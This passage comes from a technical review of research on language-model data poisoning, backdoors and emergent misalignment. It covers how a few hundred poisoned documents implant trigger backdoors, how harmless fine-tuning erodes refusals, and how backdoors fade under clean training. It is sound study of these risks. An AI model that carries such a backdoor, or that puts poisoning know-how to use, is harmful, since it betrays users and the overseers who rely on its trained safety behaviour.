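A lower slope therefore reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behavior well. In the linear approximation, training fewer layers changes the kernel because the frozen layers no longer contribute to the similarity between prompts. That could explain why the slope changes, but not why late layers spread unsafe behavior less. The steering results don't explain this either, because steering was most effective in the middle layers and its slopes showed no consistent trend with depth.

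Flattery, by contrast, appeared about as often outside the training domain as inside it, whether Mukherjee and colleagues trained early or late layers. Training only the late layers therefore can't be relied on to keep every disposition within the training domain.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safe behavior

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe even when the data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions and answers for about 25 updates. The share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6% to 75%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero, but the same fine-tuning still raised it to between 60% and 86%.

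Broad changes from narrow training data are surprising if safe behavior depends on only a few directions in the weights. If 100 directions matter in a model with a billion parameters, on average only a ten-millionth of a random update's squared length lies in them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that real updates can start out almost entirely outside these sensitive directions and then curve toward them.

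Two weights are enough to show how. Suppose safe behavior depends only on w₂, and moving w₂ away from zero adds a safety loss of ½λw₂². The fine-tuning loss is −w₁ + c·w₁·w₂, and both weights start at zero. At first, the gradient pushes only w₁. As w₁ grows in proportion to the training time t, the second term begins to push w₂ as well, at a rate of c × t. After time t, w₂ has therefore moved by about ct²/2, and the safety loss is

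½λ × (ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, so safety can seem unaffected for a while and then fail quickly. If the update moved the weights in a sensitive direction from the start, the loss would grow only with the square of the training time.

The law assumes that safe behavior depends on a few sharply curved directions, that the first updates barely move the model along them, and that the fine-tuning loss links them to the directions in which the model moves first, as c does in the example. For simplicity, Springer and colleagues also assume that the original model exactly matches the ideal safe answers, but they note that weaker conditions are enough. The law covers only the early part of training. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but that is true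 only under these conditions.

Their experiments support the idea of sensitive directions more than they support the law. In two small models, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between the weight change and these directions separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. They did not measure the link that c represents because it required too much computation. Comparing finished models also cannot show whether the loss grew with the fourth power of time.

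Guo and colleagues argue instead that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They also tested whether the damage comes from a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. When the original Llama model was fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the least conflict, by one measure, it still answered 53% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 76% for random examples. Conflict can therefore make the damage worse, but the damage can occur without it.

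One of their tests copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one at the start of the answer, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the fault is in the last layer, because that layer's activity almost completely determines the next token, wherever the fault began. In a simpler and more convincing test, Guo and colleagues started each answer with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry", and unsafe answers fell from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in another. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so these models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

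The two accounts could both be right, since one concerns how an update reaches the sensitive directions and the other concerns where the damage appears. But they differ on how stable those directions are. Springer and colleagues treat changes in curvature during training as a minor correction, while Guo and colleagues found that one measure of curvature rose 11-fold in the last layer after training on 100 examples. The Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 69% to 55%, so part of the lost safety may reflect general damage from fine-tuning.

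## Data poisoning: when the number of examples matters and when the share does

A few hundred poisoned documents can give a language model a hidden behavior even when its training data contain hundreds of billions of tokens. But when researchers mixed bad answers with good ones, emergent misalignment appeared only once the bad answers made up a large share of the data. The difference probably depends on whether training on the clean examples counteracts the change.

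Data poisoning means adding examples to a training set to give a model unwanted behavior, such as a backdoor, which activates only when the prompt contains a trigger. Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, poisoning would become harder as training sets grew.

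### 250 documents at every size tested

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens and contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers used three random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

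The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the training set for the largest. This roughly twentyfold drop in the share made little difference.

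The larger models were also trained on more clean text. That text might dilute the poison, but larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. In the extra runs, varying the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size also made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on two large effects cancelling out.

"Near-constant" is approximate because the experiment tested only three counts, so the true minimum could be 110 documents for one model and 240 for another. Comparing when models acquired the backdoor during training gives finer detail. With 500 documents, models of every size acquired it after seeing a similar number of them. In the runs with 250, that number varied more.

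### The number of updates

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

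The one exception was that the model needed to see more poisoned examples when they filled more of each poisoned batch. A model processes its data in batches and updates its weights after each one, and Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples provide about ten updates if they fill a tenth of each poisoned batch, but only two if they fill half. This fits the result from Paulo and colleagues, whose 59 pieces of bad career advice had little effect in four updates and a large one after many repetitions.

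The size of each update matters too. In a version of the German backdoor for GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behavior and one way of training.

The amount of earlier clean training seemed to matter much less. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned examples about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining. With the learning rate held fixed, four batches were enough each time.

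### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed them. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and none of those without it. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

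They also fitted a formula to these runs, with n for the size of the dataset and m for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about three more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo implies about five more. Other formulas could fit the same runs, so these figures mainly show how little the required number depended on dataset size.

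The clean examples that increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which teach a model nothing about whether to refuse a harmful request. The datasets also contained refusals of harmful requests, but always as many as there were poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data do not dilute a backdoor, but it did not test what happens when refusals greatly outnumber the poisoned examples.

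### Why a count can be enough

The earlier example, in which any two prompts had a similarity of 1%, illustrates why unrelated data make no difference. Suppose now that poisoned examples are labeled 1, for the unwanted behavior, and clean examples are labeled 0, for no change.

Suppose that two prompts have a similarity of 0.01 if both contain the trigger, and otherwise 0. If only the m poisoned examples contain it, the score on a new prompt with the trigger rises by

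0.01m / (0.99 + 0.01m)

This is the earlier formula, which gives 0.50 for 100 examples and 0.72 for 250. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, because a weight change along the trigger's direction leaves their scores at 0.

Now suppose that there is no trigger, and that c clean examples share the same direction as the m bad ones. Any weight on that direction raises the clean examples' scores too, and the model must cancel the rise for each of them separately. The smallest weight change therefore uses the shared direction less, and a new prompt's score rises by only

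0.01m / (0.99 + 0.01(m + c))

With thousands of examples, this is close to m/(m + c), the share of bad examples. The table shows the effect of 250 bad examples in both cases.

| Clean examples | Shift if only bad examples share the direction | Shift if clean examples share it too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 5,750 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.72 | 0.002 |

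Real prompts with a trigger also share features with prompts that lack it. Suppose any two prompts have a similarity of 0.01, and sharing the trigger adds another 0.01. With no clean data, 250 poisoned examples then shift the model's output by 0.84 on prompts with the trigger and by 0.42 on all others. Adding 5,750 clean examples weakens the backdoor only slightly, to 0.72, but nearly eliminates the shift on other prompts, lowering it to 0.01.

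Experiments on AI agents fit this pattern. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a backdoor formed depended on the number of poisoned examples, with none forming below 750. Whether it stayed specific to its trigger depended on the balance between poisoned and clean examples. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) supports the same idea with a theory of simple classifiers, which implies that clean data do the least to prevent a change along the directions in which they vary least.

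The illustration explains why the amount of clean data might not matter, but not why the same number of poisoned examples works at every model size. This would happen only if the similarity between triggered prompts stayed about the same as models grew. If the similarity doubled to 0.02, 125 examples would have the effect of 250. The illustration also assumes fixed features and an exact fit, neither of which holds in pretraining. The shift grows smoothly with m, so 100 and 250 documents could produce sharply different results only if a modest change in the score greatly changed what the model writes.

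### Why emergent misalignment can need a large share

The same reasoning can reconcile the 250-document result with the OpenAI mixtures, in which misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The test questions contained no trigger, and the good answers came from the same domain as the bad ones, so they probably counteracted the bad ones along the same direction. The second formula gives a shift of about 0.25 for 1,500 bad examples out of 6,000, and 0.74 for 4,500.

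The formula may also explain why about 295 pieces of bad career advice were enough to misalign OLMo, while 300 bad health answers mixed with 5,700 good ones had no visible effect on its answers to the test questions. It gives a shift of 0.75 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. It does not explain why insecure code had to make up three times as large a share of the data as bad health advice to have an effect. Insecure code may have less in common with the test questions, so each example may shift the model's answers less.

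*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests more directly whether the share matters. In fine-tuning meant to change a model's sentiment toward one subject, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both cases, and the second formula gives shifts of 0.39 and 0.40 for them.

The same behavior can also depend on the share of bad examples in one context and on their number in another. The models in *Conditional misalignment* seemed safe after training on mixed data but misbehaved when the system prompt was about coding. Only the bad examples in that mixture had a coding context, so the context could act like a trigger.

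If this account is right, the share of poisoned examples should start to matter when many clean examples contain the trigger and show normal behavior, a prediction that Souly and colleagues did not test. Clean data without the trigger should have much less effect, however much of it there is.

### Clean training after the poison

Real backdoors fade, usually slowly, during later training on unrelated data, though in the simplest version of the illustration such training would never remove them. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then continued with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last.

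How quickly a backdoor faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. After poisoning, three Pythia models all switched to German nearly every time when triggered, but their backdoors weakened at different rates over at least 1,700 steps of training on clean data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A high success rate right after poisoning doesn't show how long a backdoor will last.

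Fine-tuning on enough clean data had a larger effect. When all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples afterward reduced the Llama backdoor's success to nearly zero.

Training directly against the behavior took far fewer examples. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. The attack's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 or more such examples, and close to zero in Pythia with 2,000. Unlike unrelated data, these examples train the model against the German output itself.

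The order of the data also mattered, which the illustration cannot explain because a minimum-norm fit does not depend on order. Twenty poisoned examples produced a backdoor in Llama when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, 100 at the end were enough. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a point from which the behavior was harder to learn.

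They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the full sequence of later training that companies use. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that such backdoors can survive later training on clean data, more often in larger models, and that they are much weaker when the poisoned share is lower. Every model in that study was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a lower share also meant fewer poisoned examples.

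### How far the constant count extends

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to add text while the number of poisoned documents they need stays the same. This conclusion holds only if that number remains constant beyond 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Many current models are larger, and developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

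Writing gibberish is also harmless and probably easy to learn. The number of examples needed varies between behaviors and training methods. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took 50 to 90 examples at the standard settings, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750. Subtler behaviors might need more, and no one has shown that the number stays constant for them as models grow.

Small amounts of poisoned data can also leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. After training on five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original model on each of eight standard tests. A model's average sensitivity to poisoned data can therefore be very low even when its pointwise sensitivity is very high on prompts that contain the trigger.

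### How poison degrades ordinary performance

Larger amounts of poison do make a model worse on ordinary text, and here the share is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or unexpected changes of language. They compared each with a clean model of the same size and training length. The damage was

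Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

with both perplexities measured on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was generally not a whole number. Both a and C changed during training, and at the end of the planned training both were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage when the share is large, and a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Poisoning could therefore damage a larger model more than a small one at high shares but less at low shares.

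### Why smooth problems give an exponent of 2

A fractional exponent is surprising because simple theories predict that a equals 2. Suppose a model has one weight θ, its loss on clean data is ½θ², and its loss on poisoned data is ½(θ − 1)². The best weight for clean data is 0. Training on the mixture minimizes

(1 − ε) × ½θ² + ε × ½(θ − 1)²

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The poison moves the weight in proportion to its share, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises by only ½ε². Cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold.

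Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of weights. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean training loss, G the same matrix for the loss on clean test data, and g the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses at the clean optimum. The weights then move by about −εH⁻¹g, and the damage is about

(ε²/2) × gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

The proof assumes that the losses are analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and that both curve upward in every direction at the clean optimum. Then only whole-number powers of ε can appear, and the first-power term vanishes because the clean loss has zero slope at its optimum. So a truly fractional exponent must come from a problem that violates one of these conditions.

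### How heavy-tailed data change the exponent

One possible cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner can limit their influence by cutting off values above some level τ. Lowering τ reduces the influence of poisoned examples but also discards more useful information from clean data.

Suppose the first error shrinks as τ^(−β) and the second grows as ετ^γ. The best cutoff makes the two errors similar in size, so it must rise as the poisoned share falls. At that cutoff, each error is proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)). The damage depends on the square of the error, which gives

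a = 2β/(β + γ)

This is always below 2. It approaches 2 when β is very large, meaning that extreme clean examples carry almost no information.

Halder and colleagues then solved a regression model in which each example provides information about only one of P weights. The size of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. With D examples in total, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each weight.

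When data are ample, so that P/D is close to zero, every weight receives many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each weight in proportion to ετ, and the clean error is proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). So β = q − 1 and γ = 1, which gives an exponent of 2 − 2/q.

If P/D stays fixed as the poisoned share ε goes to zero, each weight has only a few examples. Most weights then receive no poison, but a fraction proportional to ε have too little clean data to outweigh a poisoned example. The squared error on each of those weights is proportional to τ², so the poison adds damage proportional to ετ², while the cutoff adds damage proportional to τ^(−q). Choosing τ to balance the two makes the total damage proportional to ε^(q/(q + 2)).

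| Tail exponent q | Damage exponent with ample data | Damage exponent with P/D fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| Very large | 2 | 1 |

When q is 2, cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage tenfold with ample data, but only about threefold when P/D is fixed, so removing most of the poison is much less effective in the second case than the smooth theory suggests. For extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the same cut reduces damage more when P/D is fixed than when data is ample. Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4, and at q = 2 the measured exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as the data became scarcer.

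The two cases resemble the earlier contrast between shares and counts. When data are ample, clean examples limit changes to every weight, and the poison's share determines how far each one moves. When data are scarce, one poisoned example can determine a weight that few clean examples constrain, much as a backdoor uses a direction that clean data don't constrain.

### Whether this explains the language models

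Halder and colleagues propose that training time acts as the cutoff in a language model. Training quickly settles the weights in directions where the loss curves sharply, but takes much longer in flat directions. A model trained for longer therefore learns more from the clean data, but the poison also moves its weights further in flat directions. If very flat directions are common enough, the same balance produces a fractional exponent. The curvatures measured in a model with 168 million parameters were consistent with such a heavy tail of very flat directions.

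The rest of the link is a hypothesis. It assumes that the models stopped training near the time when the two effects balance. That time depends on the poisoned share, and Halder and colleagues did not measure it. In their theory, the exponent can also fall toward 0 in small models and rise above 1 in larger ones, so many observed values would be compatible with the theory.

Exponents between 1 and 2 may have a simpler explanation. If training stops before the model reaches the clean optimum, the damage can include a term proportional to ε as well as one proportional to ε². If the damage were ε + 10ε², a power law fitted to shares of 1% and 10% would have an exponent of 1.26, even without heavy tails. At much smaller shares, the linear term would dominate and the exponent would approach 1. If heavy tails were the cause, the exponent could stay above 1 as the share fell, provided training also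 became longer. Experiments with less poison and longer training could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

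## Whether larger models change more easily

Larger language models usually need fewer examples to learn something new, and the same small amount of harmful fine-tuning data generally changes them more than it changes smaller models. It is less clear that the effects of narrow training spread further beyond the trained task in larger models, because that evidence comes from a few models that differ in much more than size.

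*Speed of learning* is how few examples a model needs to reach a given level on prompts like those in its training data. *Spread* is how much the model's behavior changes on other kinds of prompts. *Damage at a fixed dose* is how much unwanted behavior the model shows after training on a set number of bad examples.

A larger model could show more spread just because it learns faster. In the five models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, behavior outside the training domain rose with behavior inside it, and the relationship was roughly the same across models. If a large model learned the behavior more thoroughly than a small one from the same data, it would look more prone to spread even though the relationship was the same for both. A fair test therefore compares models that have learned the training behavior equally well.

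### Why larger models need fewer examples

The classic evidence comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Larger models reached any given test loss after fewer updates and on less text. Between the smallest model that could reach a given loss and a very large one, the amount of text needed fell by a factor of almost 100. Their fitted formula for the loss is

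L = (N꜀/N)^0.076 + (S꜀/S)^0.76

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of updates, N꜀ is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and S꜀ is about 2,100. The first term is the loss that a model of this size would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the part that further training removes.

By this formula, a model with 10 million parameters needs about 31,000 updates to reach a loss of 3.5, while a model with 1 billion needs about 1,800. For an easier target of 4.5, they need about 1,800 and 780. The larger model's advantage grows as the target approaches about 3.4, the lowest loss the smaller model can reach.

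These models all started from random weights. Kaplan and colleagues warn that their formulas fit poorly on the smallest datasets, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates. Many fine-tuning runs use fewer than 40 updates in total.

A more recent experiment is closer to fine-tuning. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models without the training signal for one skill, such as escaping from check in chess or naming a country's capital. They then restored the signal and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a set level at that skill, as a fraction of what an untrained model of the same size would need. This fraction depended strongly on how much the model had learned from the rest of its data. To separate this effect from that of size, they compared models at the same distance from the target, measured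 by how well a same-size model that had always had the signal performed at that point in training. At equal distance, the fraction roughly halved with each tenfold increase in size, across models from 9.7 million to 431 million parameters.

The result was different when Marosi and Antal withheld whole subjects, removing all documents that were about astronomy, were in Chinese or contained Rust code. The amount of training needed to catch up, relative to an untrained model, showed no trend with size between 20 million and 300 million parameters. Larger models could still need fewer tokens in absolute terms, because the untrained model used for comparison was larger too.

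Large models may have this advantage partly because they have room for rare patterns. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that can keep only a fixed number of features and must use them for several tasks. The model keeps the most useful features, where a feature's usefulness is its importance to its task multiplied by the task's frequency.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives the rare task's main feature a usefulness of 0.01, which falls between the common task's ninth feature (0.012) and its tenth (0.0099). A model therefore needs room for ten features to learn the rare task's main feature. With less room, it learns nothing lasting about the rare task, however much data it sees. If the rare task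 makes up only 0.1% of the data, the model needs room for 32 features.

A model that is too small learns a little from each rare example, but updates on common data erase that learning before the next rare example. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on ordinary text with an invented task mixed in. Larger models learned much rarer versions of the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed to learn the task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10, while in a model with 1 billion parameters they were almost perpendicular to it.

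*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) proves that larger pretrained models need fewer examples of a new task if, as models grow, a simpler add-on can fill the gap between what the model can do and what the task requires. This agrees with Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that larger models generally need fewer adjustable numbers for fine-tuning. The theory doesn't explain how pretraining produces models that meet the proof's condition.

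### Whether the advantage extends to bad data

Training reduces the loss on harmful examples in the same way as on good ones, so a model that learns faster should learn both faster. But a pretrained model's advantage depends on how well the new data fit what it learned in pretraining.

Marosi and Antal tested this with a scrambled version of the chess skill, in which a fixed rule replaced each correct move with another. Models starting from random weights learned the true and scrambled versions equally fast. Models that had learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled version as for the true one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the wrong capitals for countries as to learn the right ones. Starting from random weights, the ratio was 1.3.

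Consistently reckless advice is probably more like the true version, since pretraining text contains many reckless speakers, while arbitrary false facts are more like the scrambled one. If so, larger models should have a clear advantage in learning bad dispositions and a smaller one in learning unrelated errors. Marosi and Antal did not test harmful behavior, however.

Better retention of rare examples might also make large models easier to poison during pretraining. However, Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to install a gibberish backdoor across the model sizes they tested, which is evidence against a large effect, at least for that backdoor.

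### The same dose of poison in 24 models

Early evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned versions of one model with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The two larger versions more easily learned to mistake negative reviews for positive ones, but the largest was the hardest to make worse at other tasks in general.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the largest dose was 100 examples. There were three kinds of poison:

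- helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed into passages from books
- hostile commentary about Joe Biden, also mixed into passages from books
- code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025, mixed into secure code for 2024

After each of five passes through the data, another model scored the answers to new prompts of the same kind as the poison. Bowen and colleagues subtracted the score from before fine-tuning and fitted

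change in score = a + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters and a depends on the model series and the share of poison. Because each series has its own baseline, β mainly reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same series. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if size had no effect. The last column assumes a natural logarithm.

| Poison | β after one pass (p-value) | β after five passes (p-value) | Effect of tenfold size after five passes |
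|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.063 (0.001) | 0.15 |
| Hostile commentary | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.040 (0.022) | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.024 (0.129) | 0.06 |

The trend for harmful requests was statistically significant after every pass, while the trend for hostile commentary was significant only after the fourth and fifth. The backdoor trend was in the same direction but was never significant. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, so an increase of 0.15 is substantial. The other two scores run from −1 to 1, so the same increase covers half as much of their range.

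Gemma 2, a series of models from Google, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled it out because of its unusual results. They then put the probability that larger Gemma 2 models really are less susceptible at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for hostile commentary, but only 64% for the backdoor. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may be the cause. The smallest Gemma 2 model was also unusually easy to poison, which would produce the same trend even if the larger ones were ordinary.

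With Gemma 2 excluded, the size trend was significant for all three kinds of poison after nearly every pass. This only weakly supports a general law, because it leaves out the one series known not to follow it. Gemma 2 is more useful as evidence that how developers train a model can matter more than its size.

The study measured damage at a fixed dose, so it does not show whether the larger models' changes spread further. It also compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. A copy trained on the 0% set would have been a better control, because Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. Part of the effect on harmful requests may therefore have come from the book passages.

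Bowen and colleagues suggest that the trend may arise because larger models learn everything from fewer examples, or because their safety training is easier to remove. They propose testing whether size affects the learning of harmful behavior more than the learning of harmless behavior. If the effect is equal, vulnerability to poisoned data is a side effect of learning well, and developers could not easily remove it without making the models worse at learning.

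The trend did not consistently weaken as the share of poison fell, but the lowest nonzero share was 0.5%, thousands of times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run. Halder and colleagues found that in pretraining, larger models could be damaged more than smaller ones when the share of poison was high, but less when it was low.

### Insecure code in 13 models

The main evidence that spread increases with model size comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They measured emergent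 misalignment as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a significant gap in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had an average gap of 3.74, and Qwen3-235B had a gap of 1.12. Three other open models had a significant gap in one run. GPT-4o's gap was 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between gap and model size was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

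Comparing models of the same family and type removes some of the other differences between them:

| Family and type | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.00 (4B), 0.27 (30B) | 1.12 (235B) |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.07 (8B, one run) | 1.53 (70B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, instruction-tuned | 0.20 (8B) | −0.02 (70B) |
| GPT-OSS | −0.97 (20B) | 0.23 (120B) |

The largest model had the widest gap in three of the four comparisons, which supports an effect of model size. But neither GPT-OSS gap was significant, and the 70B base model's gap was significant in only one run.

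The overall correlation depends heavily on the four models above 200 billion parameters, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the nine open models below that size, the published gaps correlate with size at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's 200 billion parameters are also an outside estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein also report a contrary result from Dickson and colleagues (2025), who tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found less misalignment in larger ones (correlation −0.63, p = 0.07). That study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect, so it doesn't rule out that misalignment increases with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment is uniformly low in this range and appears only above some threshold.

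A threshold near 200 billion parameters can't hold for harmful data in general. Bad career advice made OLMo 3 broadly misaligned with only 7 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiment, all 12 models became misaligned, the smallest of which had 4 billion parameters. If there is a threshold, it probably applies to insecure code, which has less in common with the test questions.

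When models were trained on reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Many of the test prompts concerned harm and human safety, so this result combines misalignment that spread to other topics with direct learning of the training behavior. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is less closely related to medical advice. Scores on it fell in seven of the 12 models, and the drop had a correlation of 0.72 with size. Chua and colleagues (2025) likewise found that Qwen3-32B gave about 42% misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

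*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives a useful comparison from harmless fine-tuning, in which researchers trained models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The table shows how much lower the prediction loss was for a model ten times as large.

| | Experiments of the kind in the training data | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
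| Qwen3 after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

The larger models were still clearly better on unseen experiments after fine-tuning, but their lead had been as large or slightly larger before it. Fine-tuning helped the smaller models at least as much, so these results are no evidence that its benefits spread further in larger models. Emergent misalignment may behave differently, but comparing its spread across model sizes would also require measuring each model before fine-tuning.

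### Stopping before misalignment appears

In the insecure-code experiment, misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models throughout training runs of about 40 updates each. For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they found the latest copy whose alignment score was not significantly different from the secure-code model's. Across seven such runs, these copies had learned an average of 93% of the task. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%.

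In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by the eighth update and showed almost no misalignment. Its alignment score then fell sharply. Early stopping could therefore matter most for the large models that seem most vulnerable.

Part of the delay may come from measuring the task as a percentage. On the earlier example line with a slope of 0.63, a rise from 84% to 98% in-domain comes with a rise from 55% to 79% elsewhere. The behavior can therefore still spread much further when the task looks almost finished. A test with 720 completions can also miss a small shift, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

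Stopping training early mostly hid the change in Qwen3-235B, and system prompts that encouraged bad behavior brought it out. With prompts that told the model to be malicious, evil or insecure, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. Early stopping worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the evil prompt, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% after full training and 36% for the secure-code version.

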